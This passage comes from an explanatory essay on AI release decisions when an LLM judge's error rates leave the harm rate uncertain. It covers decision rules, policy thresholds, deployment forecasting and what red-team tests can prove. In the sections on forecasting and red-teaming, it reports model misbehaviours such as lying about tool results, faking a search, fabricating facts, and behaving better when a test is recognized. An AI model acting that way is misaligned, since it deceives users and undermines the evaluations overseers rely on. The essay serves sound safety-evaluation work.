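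Salako and Muhammad describe their approach as a special case of gamma-minimax with two actions, accept and reject, so it carries over easily to release decisions. Suppose that, after seeing the flag rate, the developer is still fairly confident that the judge's specificity is at most 98%. If so, many of the flags are false alarms and the harm rate is at most 1.47%. If not, it could be as high as 3.60%. With a confidence of q, the highest possible mean is

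q × 1.47% + (1 − q) × 3.60%

This is at most 2% if q is at least about 75%. The developer can then release the model without assuming anything about sensitivity or specificity beyond the original limits.

The required confidence depends on the kind of loss. If a penalty applies to any harm rate above 2%, and the developer can accept at most a 9% chance of exceeding that rate, the required confidence is 91% instead of 75%. Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the worst for every purpose. An assessor who finds the worst prior for one question and reuses it for another will be too optimistic.

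### Whether these choices are less arbitrary

The developer still has to choose α or the set of priors, and a critic could say that this is no less arbitrary than choosing a single prior. In the running example, a developer with an α of 0.45 releases the model and one with an α of 0.50 holds it. Under gamma-minimax, one pessimistic prior can determine the decision. A developer whose set contains only the priors with means of 1.61% and 1.86% releases the model, but holds it after adding the prior with a mean of 2.07%.

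The usual reply is that a set of priors requires fewer commitments. A full prior on the judge's accuracy assigns a probability to every combination of sensitivity and specificity. The developer in the last example needs to defend only one claim, that it is at least 75% confident in a specificity of 98% or less. This is an advantage because other people can dispute the claim directly and collect labels to test it.

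But a single commitment can still have a large effect. In the self-driving example, lowering the assessor's initial confidence from 90% to 10% multiplies the required mileage by seven. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence partly on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. For a developer, the equivalent would be the judge's record on earlier models. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that it is still unclear how best to turn varied evidence into a few probabilities.

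The reply works less well for Hurwicz's rule. The rule requires only one number, α, but α expresses an attitude to risk, so labelling cannot show that 0.45 is wrong. A developer can at least fix α before the test and use the same value for every model, so that it cannot pick whichever value permits release. It can also publish the break-even value of 0.48, so that a regulator who would give the worst case more than half the weight knows that they would have held the model.

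## What the release threshold stands for

So far the 2% release threshold has been a break-even point between releasing the model and holding it back. A threshold can also be a limit set by law or company policy, or a stand-in for a comparison with the model people already use. Much of the disagreement between the rules depends on which of these the developer means. In the running example, the rules give different answers if 2% is a break-even point. They all lead to holding the model back if 2% is a strict limit with a heavy penalty, and they can all lead to release if the decision is whether to replace a more harmful model.

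### Break-even points and strict limits

A harm rate slightly above the break-even point does little damage. At 2.1%, releasing the model loses 0.05 per output on average, compared with 0.80 at 3.60%. A suitable rule therefore depends on how far above or below the threshold the harm rate could be. Minimax regret and Bayesian expected loss both meet this requirement, but only the second needs a prior. The worst-case rule is a poor fit because it leaves out the possible gain of 0.73 per output. A developer might still want to use it if the worst outcome would be far more damaging than c reflects, but the better remedy is to raise c, which lowers the threshold.

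A model at 2.1% breaks a strict 2% limit just as a model at 3.60% does, so the midpoint rule, which compares distances from the threshold, is no longer justified. Suppose that exceeding the limit is always ten times as bad as holding a model needlessly. For any range that straddles the limit, the largest regret is then 10 from releasing and 1 from holding. A developer who uses minimax regret to choose between full release and holding will therefore hold every such model, as under the worst-case rule.

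Bayesian expected loss leads to the same decision in the example, because under both flat priors the chance of exceeding 2% is far above the 9% ceiling that this penalty implies. This agreement depends on treating a breach as much worse than a needless hold. If the two were equally bad, minimax regret would rank release and hold equally, and the two flat priors would lead to different decisions.

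The worst-case rule works best when the authority that set the limit expects developers to show that they comply. If the authority tolerates a small chance of a breach, and the developer has a defensible probability distribution for the harm rate, a ceiling on that chance works better.

Limits and break-even points also differ in who weighs the benefits. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that guidance in other industries often tells companies to disregard benefits once a risk exceeds the unacceptable level. They argue that this applies when a company uses a threshold, but that whoever defines the threshold should always consider the benefits. A developer who treats a legal limit as a break-even point may therefore count the benefits a second time.

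In practice, few limits come from a calculation like b/c. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. With differences that large, a developer can't assume a limit marks the point where harms start to outweigh benefits.

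### Counting caution twice

A strict threshold may already allow for uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues suggest setting risk thresholds lower to create a "margin of safety", with a larger margin for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. The margin protects against setting the threshold too high and against underestimating the risk. The worst-case rule also protects against underestimating the risk, because it uses the upper bound U. A developer who applies the rule to a threshold that already includes a margin may therefore be allowing for that error twice.

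Suppose a policy team lowers the threshold from 2% to 1% to allow for errors by the judge. If the developer then applies the worst-case rule, the highest flag rate that passes falls from 1.89% to about 1.2%. A judge with a specificity of 98.5%, the middle of the developer's limits, flags 1.5% of outputs from a completely harmless model. That model would pass with the 2% threshold but fail with the 1% one.

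A developer can check whether its threshold includes a margin for uncertainty by asking whether it would release a model whose harm rate it knew to be slightly above the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and the developer would release a model known to be at 1.5%, the threshold includes some margin.

Putting the allowance in the rule is usually better than putting it in the threshold. As the developer learns more about the judge, U gets closer to the true harm rate and the allowance shrinks, much as an engineer's guard band shrinks with a better instrument. A lowered threshold stays just as strict however much the developer learns. The main argument for lowering the threshold is that developers can't change one set by a regulator, but they choose the limits on the judge's errors and might make them too narrow.

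The threshold and the probability estimate can both reasonably include an allowance for caution if the two allowances cover different things. For instance, the Dutch nuclear industry requires an accident that kills 100 people to be 100 times less likely than one that kills ten. Koessler and colleagues describe this as aversion to large accidents. The requirement doesn't compensate for measurement error, so combining it with a cautious estimate of the probability wouldn't count the same concern twice.

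### Replacing a model already in use

Suppose the developer will keep using the current model if it holds the candidate, and both models bring the same benefit per output. The same judge flags 3.6% of the current model's outputs, which gives a harm-rate range of 1.19% to 4.46%. The candidate's range of 0.54% to 3.60% overlaps most of this. If the two ranges are taken separately, the candidate's harm rate could be anywhere from 3.92 percentage points lower than the current model's to 2.41 points higher, so the developer seems to need a decision rule again.

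However, the ends of the ranges rest on different assumptions about the judge. For the candidate to be at 3.60% and the current model at 1.19%, the judge would have to be lenient with the candidate and strict with the current model. If it is equally accurate on both, subtracting one correction formula from the other gives:

θ_current − θ_candidate = (p_current − p_candidate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

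For any judge that performs better than chance, the denominator is positive, so the model with the lower flag rate is safer regardless of the judge's exact accuracy. With the developer's limits, the denominator is between 0.675 and 0.945. Dividing the 0.6-point difference in flag rates by these figures puts the candidate's harm rate 0.63 to 0.89 points below the current model's. The developer therefore knows the improvement to within about a quarter of a point, even though the candidate's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.54% to 3.60%.

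Switching to the candidate gains between 0.32 and 0.44 per output. The candidate dominates the current model, so it is the better choice under the worst-case rule, minimax regret, and Bayesian expected loss with any prior that keeps the judge's accuracy within the limits.

With 10,000 judged outputs from each model, the standard error of the difference in flag rates is about 0.25 points, so the observed difference is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. Judging more outputs would make it clearer whether the difference is real, but it would barely narrow the range for either model's harm rate.

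Still, a model can be safer than the current one without being safe enough. Both may have harm rates above 2%, in which case the best choice might be to withdraw the current model and release nothing. Comparing the two models rules out keeping the current one, but the rules still disagree on whether to release the candidate or have no model at all, which was the original problem. This disagreement matters less if withdrawing the current model is unrealistic.

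Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip. If a company allows each new model's harm rate to be up to 0.2 points higher than the last, ten releases could raise the rate by 2 points without any of them failing the test. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it isn't obvious which baseline to use. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include the risk from current AI systems and, if so, whether it should count the company's own systems or only its competitors'. They warn that if companies can count the risks they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

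### When the judge's errors differ between models

The comparison fails if the judge is more accurate on one model's outputs than on the other's. Ameur and colleagues show that this can happen even if the judge doesn't know which model it is grading. It may be less accurate on long outputs, for example, and one model may produce more of them. They work out the error that results when an evaluator measures the judge's accuracy on a calibration set and reuses it for another model. With unlimited data, the corrected harm rate is off by:

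[θ × (sens_model − sens_cal) + (1 − θ) × (spec_cal − spec_model)] / (sens_cal + spec_cal − 1)

The subscripts show whether the judge's accuracy is for the model being tested or for the calibration set. When harm is rare, specificity again matters far more than sensitivity. Two models appear in the wrong order when the difference between their errors favours the worse model and is larger than the true difference between the models.

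Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 82.5% on both models, but raises fewer false alarms on the candidate's outputs:

| | Current model | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Judge's specificity | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| True harm rate | 2.35% | 2.45% |
| Estimate assuming 98.3% specificity for both | 2.35% | 1.61% |

The candidate is slightly more harmful than the current model and above the 2% threshold, but a developer who calibrated the judge on the current model would conclude that the candidate was 0.74 points safer and below the threshold.

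If sensitivity is the same for both models, the candidate is certain to be safer only if specificity is no more than 0.6 points higher on its outputs than on the current model's. The developer's limits on specificity are 2 points apart, so they allow a larger difference. For a difference in sensitivity alone to make the candidate the less safe model, at a harm rate of about 2.5%, sensitivity would have to be about 24 points lower on the candidate's outputs. A difference that large is possible, since the sensitivity of the web-agent judges described earlier was lower by about 40 points or more on the longest records than on the shortest.

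Ameur and colleagues tested the problem on a partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents. When they reused one set of accuracy figures, they never recovered the agents' correct order in 250 runs, even though the figures were exactly right for the calibration data. The average error in an agent's success rate reached 24.5 points. The benchmark measured success rather than harm. They also have not tested their methods on real agents with live judges yet, so the results show that such errors can happen, but not how often.

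Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help, because voting makes the judge more accurate on the kinds of output it usually grades correctly and less accurate on the kinds it usually gets wrong. Calibrating separately for each kind of output is better in principle but needs many labels. In a simulation with 48 kinds of output, 600 labels adequately covered only 21% of the outputs to be graded, and 4,800 labels covered 80%.

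Ameur and colleagues prefer a random audit as the remedy. Experts label a random sample of each model's outputs, and a statistical model predicts the labels of all the outputs from the judge's verdicts and other features. The expert labels then correct the average prediction, so the result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In the four-agent benchmark, this kept the average error below 0.3 points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 94–95% of the time.

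In the example above, auditing a random 12% of each model's 10,000 outputs would estimate the difference in harm rates with a standard error of about 0.47 percentage points. Auditing a little over 70% of the flagged outputs and 10% of the rest would take the same number of labels and reduce the standard error to about 0.36 points. Neither audit could reliably detect a true difference of 0.10 points, but both would be much less likely to make the candidate look clearly safer.

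### Thresholds in AI policy

Most thresholds in AI companies' safety policies don't refer to harm rates. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safety measures apply. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to use, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first and use them to help choose capability thresholds. Until the estimates improve, they recommend basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, with risk thresholds as one input.

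A harm-rate threshold falls between a risk threshold and a capability threshold. Like a risk threshold, it concerns harmful results rather than abilities, but it leaves out how many outputs the model will produce and, unless the developer specifies c, how severe the harm is. How strict it is also depends on which harms it counts. If a developer sets separate 2% limits for medical advice, scams and weapons instructions, a model could pass all three with a total harm rate of almost 6%. Koessler and colleagues likewise say that risk thresholds should be stricter when they cover fewer scenarios.

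Some industries use two thresholds instead of one. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, under a common approach, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a developer set such thresholds at 0.5% and 4%, the candidate's entire range would lie between them. The developer could then release the model after taking all reasonable steps to reduce harm, without knowing the exact harm rate. Critics say this approach is vague and can lead to harmful risk aversion and stifle innovation. The developer would also need a reason for choosing 0.5% and 4%, since it could pick thresholds to fit the range.

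In the European Union, companies can use a voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company describes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, then decides whether to go ahead based on whether its model meets them. If the risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Because companies set their own thresholds, they can easily choose a threshold and a decision rule together without noticing that both contain the same allowance for uncertainty.

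The code also calls for a safety margin when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. A company that uses U in that decision should therefore say which uncertainties the margin covers beyond the judge's errors. The chapter endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, but applies it to identifying risks, by extrapolating trends in how models are developed and used. That use of the principle doesn't tell a company whether to release a model whose range extends above and below a threshold.

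This system also includes comparisons with existing models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for company safety frameworks that draws mainly on the chapter and has a section on "similarly safe or safer models" (METR, 2025). A company that relies on such a comparison would need some evidence that its tests are equally accurate on both models.

### Expected harm and release conditions

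A more ambitious approach is to estimate the harm itself. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this for cyberattacks, so that outsiders can compare companies' differently worded thresholds. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of extra attempts AI makes possible in a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then add up the results. They adjust the total for how easily attackers could access the model.

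The example is a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. The table gives the additional harm per year, in billions of dollars, for three estimates of yearly global cybercrime losses without AI. An API lets customers' software use the model, and trusted access limits that use to vetted customers.

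| Release condition | Losses of $100 billion | Losses of $500 billion | Losses of $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Trusted access | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference of $1 billion a year. None of the ranges straddles it, but a decision rule may still be necessary because the ranges reflect uncertainty only about total cybercrime losses. The other inputs, including how much each release condition limits attackers' access, are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, which they warn against using in release decisions without independent validation.

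The result for trusted access is especially fragile. Under the central estimate of losses, the harm would exceed $1 billion if attackers had just over three times the assumed access. Under the highest estimate, 1.6 times would be enough. The researchers describe the result as a target for auditors to check rather than a final conclusion.

The result for the public API is more robust. About 73% of the central estimate of $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI might also help defenders. If defenders cancelled out all of that, about $18 billion would remain, or $3.65 billion with the lowest estimate of losses. But most of the remainder depends on the simulation's 60% success rate for attacks on large companies. The researchers' other method of estimating that rate gives 8.4%, which would reduce the $3.65 billion to about $0.55 billion, below the reference. Reversing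 the conclusion therefore requires several favourable assumptions at once, but the ranges in the table don't rule them out.

The $1 billion reference comes from a California law, SB 53, which applies the figure to damage from a single incident. The estimates add up a year of mostly small crimes, so the figure is not a legal limit on these totals. It is also not a break-even point, because the calculation leaves out the AI model's benefits. Anterola and colleagues use it only for scale, and say their model should inform where companies set capability thresholds rather than decide releases.

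### Capabilities that tests can't rule out

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum capability threshold that would apply to every company. A model would need extra safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate in the simulated attack was above zero. A single success would be enough, because the lower end is zero only if every attempt fails. A model that failed all ten attempts would not need the safeguards, even though a 95% interval for its success rate would extend to 31%. The threshold therefore requires evidence that a model is dangerous, rather than the evidence of safety that the worst-case rule would require.

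OpenAI has taken the more cautious approach to some of its thresholds. Under its safety framework, a model is classified as High for biological and chemical risk if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Anterola and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met this definition but treated the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026.

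The level above High is Critical. A model can meet the Critical definition for cyber risk by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 presented its biological and cyber tests as ruling out the Critical level.

A developer that takes precautions unless tests can rule out a danger is following something like the worst-case rule. The rule is easier to defend when caution means adding safeguards than when it means withholding the model completely. After classifying GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, for instance, OpenAI added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme but still released the model.

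These classifications concern capabilities, not harm rates. A model that refuses almost every dangerous request can have a very low harm rate in testing and still be capable of helping an attacker who gets around the refusals. A much weaker model can have a high harm rate because it often gives bad medical advice. OpenAI acted on a danger that tests couldn't rule out, but its decisions don't establish what harm rate is acceptable or how to choose the limits on a judge's errors.

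## When a range is too wide to guide the decision

A range's width alone is a poor test of whether the developer needs a narrower one. Suppose the judge flagged 12% of a model's outputs. With the same limits on the judge's accuracy, the harm rate would lie between 10.3% and 16.5%, a range about twice as wide as the one in the running example. Every rate in it is far above the 2% release threshold, so the developer can hold the model without learning more. A range from 1.9% to 2.2% is only a tenth as wide as the example's. It straddles the threshold and so doesn't settle the decision, but a wrong choice would make very little difference.

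### What a wrong choice could cost

A more useful measure is the lowest maximum regret among the available actions. For a developer choosing between full release and holding, this is the smaller of U − τ and τ − L if the threshold τ lies between the range's endpoints, L and U, and 0 if it doesn't.

| Harm-rate range | Width (points) | Action with the smaller largest regret | Its largest regret (points) |
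|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3% to 16.5% | 6.3 | Hold | 0 |
| 0.54% to 3.60% | 3.1 | Hold | 1.46 |
| 0% to 2.1% | 2.1 | Release | 0.1 |
| 1.9% to 2.2% | 0.3 | Hold | 0.1 |

One percentage point of harm rate is 10,000 harmful outputs per million. In the running example, holding the model back could therefore give up benefits worth as much as preventing about 14,600 harmful outputs for every million outputs it would have produced. Releasing it to 48% of users would cut this possible loss to the equivalent of about 7,600.

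The developer can compare this figure with the cost of finding out more. Suppose the model would produce 10 million outputs in a year of service, and each harmful output does $10 of damage. The developer could forgo up to $1.46 million by holding the model for the whole year, or up to about $170,000 by holding it for six weeks during a study. A $50,000 study with a good chance of settling the question would be well worth it. If the model were instead an internal tool that produces 100,000 outputs a year, the developer could forgo at most $14,600 by holding it. The study would cost more than that, so the developer should decide with the range it has.

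A Bayesian would instead value a study by how much knowing the harm rate would improve the decision on average. With a flat distribution over the example's range, that improvement is 0.35 points, about a quarter of the largest regret, so a Bayesian would pay less for the same study. If the threshold is a strict limit with fixed penalties, narrowing the range is useful under minimax regret only if it moves one end past the limit.

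### Which study would help

Learning the exact sensitivity, one of the judge's two accuracy figures, would not settle the developer's decision, whatever its value. If the sensitivity were 70%, the harm rate would be between 0.74% and 3.60%, and if it were 95%, between 0.54% and 2.65%. Both ranges straddle the threshold, as does the range for every sensitivity in between. The largest regret of the better action would still be between 0.65 and 1.32 points.

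Learning the specificity is much more useful, because release is better if it is below about 98.4% and holding is better if it is above about 98.9%. Between those figures, the largest regret of the better action is at most about 0.3 points.

The number of harmless outputs needed to estimate specificity to within 0.25 points, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × spec × (1 − spec) / 0.0025²

For a specificity of 98.6%, near the middle of the undecided band, this is about 8,500 outputs. If the judge raised about 165 or more false alarms on those outputs, the developer could release the model, and if it raised about 78 or fewer, the developer should hold it. More false alarms favour release because they mean that fewer of the judge's original flags were real.

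Experts can estimate the judge's specificity by reading 300 outputs instead of 8,500. The developer already has 10,000 judged outputs, and the 9,700 that the judge passed are nearly all harmless, since the developer's limits allow at most 108 misses. The experts therefore only have to read the 300 flagged outputs and count the false alarms. Dividing that count by the number of harmless outputs in the whole sample, which must be between 9,640 and 9,946, gives the false-alarm rate. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the specificity about as precisely as the larger study would.

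The number of flagged outputs that are actually harmful also bounds the harm rate. If 140 of the 300 flagged outputs are harmful and the judge catches at least 70% of harms, the sample contains at most 200 harmful outputs, or 2% of the total. If 190 are harmful and the judge catches at most 95%, the sample contains at least 200. A count of 140 or fewer favours release, and a count of 190 or more favours holding. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, the count would have to be about 118 or fewer to favour release, or 219 or more to favour holding.

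Measuring sensitivity is less useful in this example, and it is also far more expensive because it requires finding the harms that the judge missed. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 220 harmful outputs, and at a harm rate of 2%, experts would have to read about 11,000 random outputs to find that many.

Suppose the experts find that 165 of the flagged outputs are harmful. Ignoring sampling error, the harm rate is then between 1.74% and 2.36%, and the right choice depends on whether the judge's sensitivity is above or below 82.5%. The largest regret from holding falls from 1.46 points to 0.26. For the product with 10 million outputs a year, that is still about $260,000, so the sensitivity study might be worth paying for. But with a margin of error of 5 points, the study could easily fail to show whether sensitivity is above or below 82.5%, and a developer with less at stake could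 reasonably stop and apply its decision rule.

The developer must also decide how cautious to be when using labels to set new limits on the judge's accuracy. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals because they want an accurate single estimate and accept some bias for less random error. With 8,500 harmless outputs, a 75% interval would narrow the margin on specificity from 0.25 points to 0.15. But the true specificity would fall outside such an interval about a quarter of the time, too often for a developer who wants the worst-case rule's guarantee.

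### A formal verdict of "not yet decided"

ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard for checking whether something meets a specified limit, allows product testers to report conformity, non-conformity or an inconclusive result. ISO recommends doing the assessment in two stages where possible.

A test that keeps the risk of passing a bad product small will often fail to pass a product that is slightly inside the limit. The purpose of a second stage is to give that product a better chance. It also makes a product just over the limit slightly more likely to pass, and ISO provides a one-stage procedure for cases where that is unacceptable.

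A developer could use the judge's flags as the first stage. In the running example, a flag rate between 1.89% and 4.35% would be inconclusive. Experts would then read the flagged outputs in a second stage, because more flags alone would not narrow the range.

ISO also expects testers to check that the results of the two stages are consistent. Suppose the experts found only 20 false alarms among the 300 flags. The judge's specificity would then be about 99.8%, above the 99.5% ceiling the developer assumed in the first stage. The developer should find out why that ceiling was wrong before relying on its other assumed limits.

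The developer should also fix the number of test stages in advance. If a model over the limit has a 5% chance of passing each independent test, a developer who keeps testing until it passes has a 23% chance of getting a pass within five tries. ISO also advises against building an allowance for measurement uncertainty into the limit itself, which avoids allowing for it twice.

The standard gives no rules for what to do after an inconclusive result, but the developer must still decide whether to make the model available during the second stage of study. Withholding it prolongs harm if people are using an older, more harmful model in the meantime. A temporary hold can also become permanent if nobody has to justify extending it.

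Before the first test, the developer should decide who will have access during a second stage of testing, when that stage will end, and which rule will apply if it is also inconclusive. A partial release is one option in the meantime, except where a few users could cause the harm on their own.

### How well tests predict behaviour after release

Even a precise harm rate for the tested outputs may not match the rate after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the two rates agree for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. After release,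 they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. OpenAI, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the median error at 1.5-fold. The main test was GPT-5.4, for which the researchers revised their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the results. These are some of the figures, per 100,000 responses:

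| Behaviour | Forecast | Measured after release | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This fault is fairly minor, but a 21-fold error in the estimated rate of a serious one could lead to a very bad release decision. OpenAI acknowledges that large errors make the method less trustworthy for such decisions.

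The forecasts also tended to be too low. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low and 7 were too high, and the five largest errors were all underestimates. A developer who used these errors to set a range around a new forecast would have to extend it much further above the forecast than below. A range from 0.67 to 3.6 times the forecast would include the measured rate for 19 of the 20 categories, but including the last one would mean raising the upper end to 21 times the forecast.

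Under the worst-case rule, the developer in the running example releases a model only if its flag rate is 1.89% or less. If the flag rate after release could be 3.5 times the forecast, the forecast would have to be about 0.54% or less. If it could be 21 times the forecast, the forecast would have to be 0.09% or less. No model could be expected to meet that standard, because even with a specificity of 99.5%, the judge would flag 0.5% of a harmless model's outputs.

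Those multipliers may be too pessimistic for a harm rate of a few percent. The four most common behaviours in the study, each with a measured rate above 200 per 100,000, had errors of 1.04-fold to 2.5-fold. Most of the largest errors also seem to have a fixable cause. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, they could separate errors due to an unrealistic test environment from errors due to changes in what users ask. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main problem, a difference between the software used for testing and the software used for real traffic. Still, these results cover only 20 categories from one release, and a developer would need results from later models to justify a narrower range.

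A simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well as the simulation overall. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It had a smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Those categories matter most for a release decision, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which ones they will be.

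None of these comparisons tests the grader's accuracy. The same grader produced the forecasts and the later measurements, so the two could agree perfectly even if half of its flags were false alarms both times. A developer therefore has to combine uncertainty about how far the flag rate might change after release with uncertainty about how many of the flags are right. The flag rate can also change while a model is in use. For the typical category, it varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this variation.

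Regulators and other outsiders usually can't see a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. With that margin, even an outsider with a perfect grader would need a forecast below about 0.18% to be confident that the real rate was below 2%. The errors were far larger for behaviours linked to AI agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

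### What a clean result can show

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A test for a rare and severe harm may well find no harmful outputs, and the developer must then decide how much that result proves.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out from the losses involved. Kaur is at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. The calculation compares two possibilities, that the model has an unacceptable harm rate θ₁ or that it has half that rate, which would be acceptable. If n independent prompts produce no harmful outputs, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by

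[(1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₁/2)]ⁿ

A developer who wants the smallest expected loss should release the model only if those odds are no higher than 1 divided by the loss ratio, the cost of releasing an unacceptable model relative to the cost of an unnecessary delay. If the developer starts with even odds, these are the numbers of prompts needed, all with harmless results:

| Loss ratio | θ₁ = 1% | θ₁ = 0.1% | θ₁ = 0.01% | θ₁ = 0.001% |
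|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The required number of prompts is roughly proportional to 1/θ₁, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many. Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an example of the most a developer could run. A clean result on that many can't halve the odds if θ₁ is below about 1.4 in 100,000. At a loss ratio of 100 to 1, the same formula gives a minimum θ₁ of about 9 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with weapons, is below these minimums, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

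Even an acceptable model would rarely produce the clean result. When θ₁ is 1% and the loss ratio is 100 to 1, the test needs 915 prompts, and a model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would have only about a 1% chance of getting through all of them without a harmful output. The test is practical only for models that are much safer than the limit. If the acceptable rate were 0.1% instead, 509 prompts would be enough, and a model at that rate would have about a 60% chance of a clean result.

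The sample sizes also assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Test sets often contain many variants of the same prompt, which tend to succeed or fail together. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 variants of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. If the test prompts are unlike what users ask, a clean result puts no limit on the harm rate in real use without a further assumption about how the test results relate to it.

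Kaur gives a real example of how the unit of counting matters. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, so a 2% threshold would fall inside it. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The published figures therefore don't give the harm rate per response, which a release decision needs because users receive individual responses.

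For harms too rare to measure this way, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would get a harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team failed, the odds that the model was dangerous would fall ninefold. A standard set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much when θ₁ is 0.1%. Three independent failures would be enough for a loss ratio of 100 to 1, but a hundred attempts by one team that learns as it goes count as a single trial.

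These percentages are only illustrations, and a developer would have to measure its own. If attackers succeed against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, one failed attack reduces the odds that the new model is dangerous by only a third. The developer could estimate the rate for dangerous models by running the attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure because it requires models that the developer already knows to be acceptable. The result could also mislead if the new model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

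## Whether to report a range or a point estimate

The people who measure a harm rate often aren't the ones who decide whether to release the model. A company's evaluation team may write a report for a release committee, and regulators and business customers may read it too. These readers can have different thresholds, opinions of the judge and decision rules. If the team reports only its conclusion that the model should be held, a reader with a 4% threshold can't tell that the whole range, 0.54% to 3.60%, is below that threshold and that every rule would lead to release.

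In *A Model of Scientific Communication*, Andrews and Shapiro define two ways to score a report. Decision risk is the average loss if every reader acts on the reported figure. Communication risk is the average loss if each reader combines the report with their own prior and then makes the best decision they can. If the loss is squared error, decision risk is the mean squared error of the reported figure, and communication risk is the average variance that remains in a reader's beliefs after reading the report.

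In one example, an analyst measures how many people buy a product at each of several prices. Everyone knows that fewer people buy at higher prices, but by chance the data may show the opposite for some pairs of prices. Sorting the purchase rates so that they fall as the price rises brings them closer to the truth, which lowers decision risk. But sorting also discards information about which price produced which result, so the unsorted data have lower communication risk. Andrews and Shapiro show that in this example every reporting rule is dominated on at least one of the two measures.

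A similar conflict can arise with a judge. If a developer assumes a specificity of 98.5%, the correction formula gives a negative harm rate whenever the flag rate is below 1.5%. Rounding up to 0% brings the estimate closer to the truth, since no harm rate is negative. But if the judge flags 1.2% of one model's outputs and 0.8% of another's, the developer would report 0% for both. A reader who believed that the specificity was 99.5% and the sensitivity 82.5% could calculate harm rates of 0.85% and 0.37% from the flag rates, but not from the rounded estimates.

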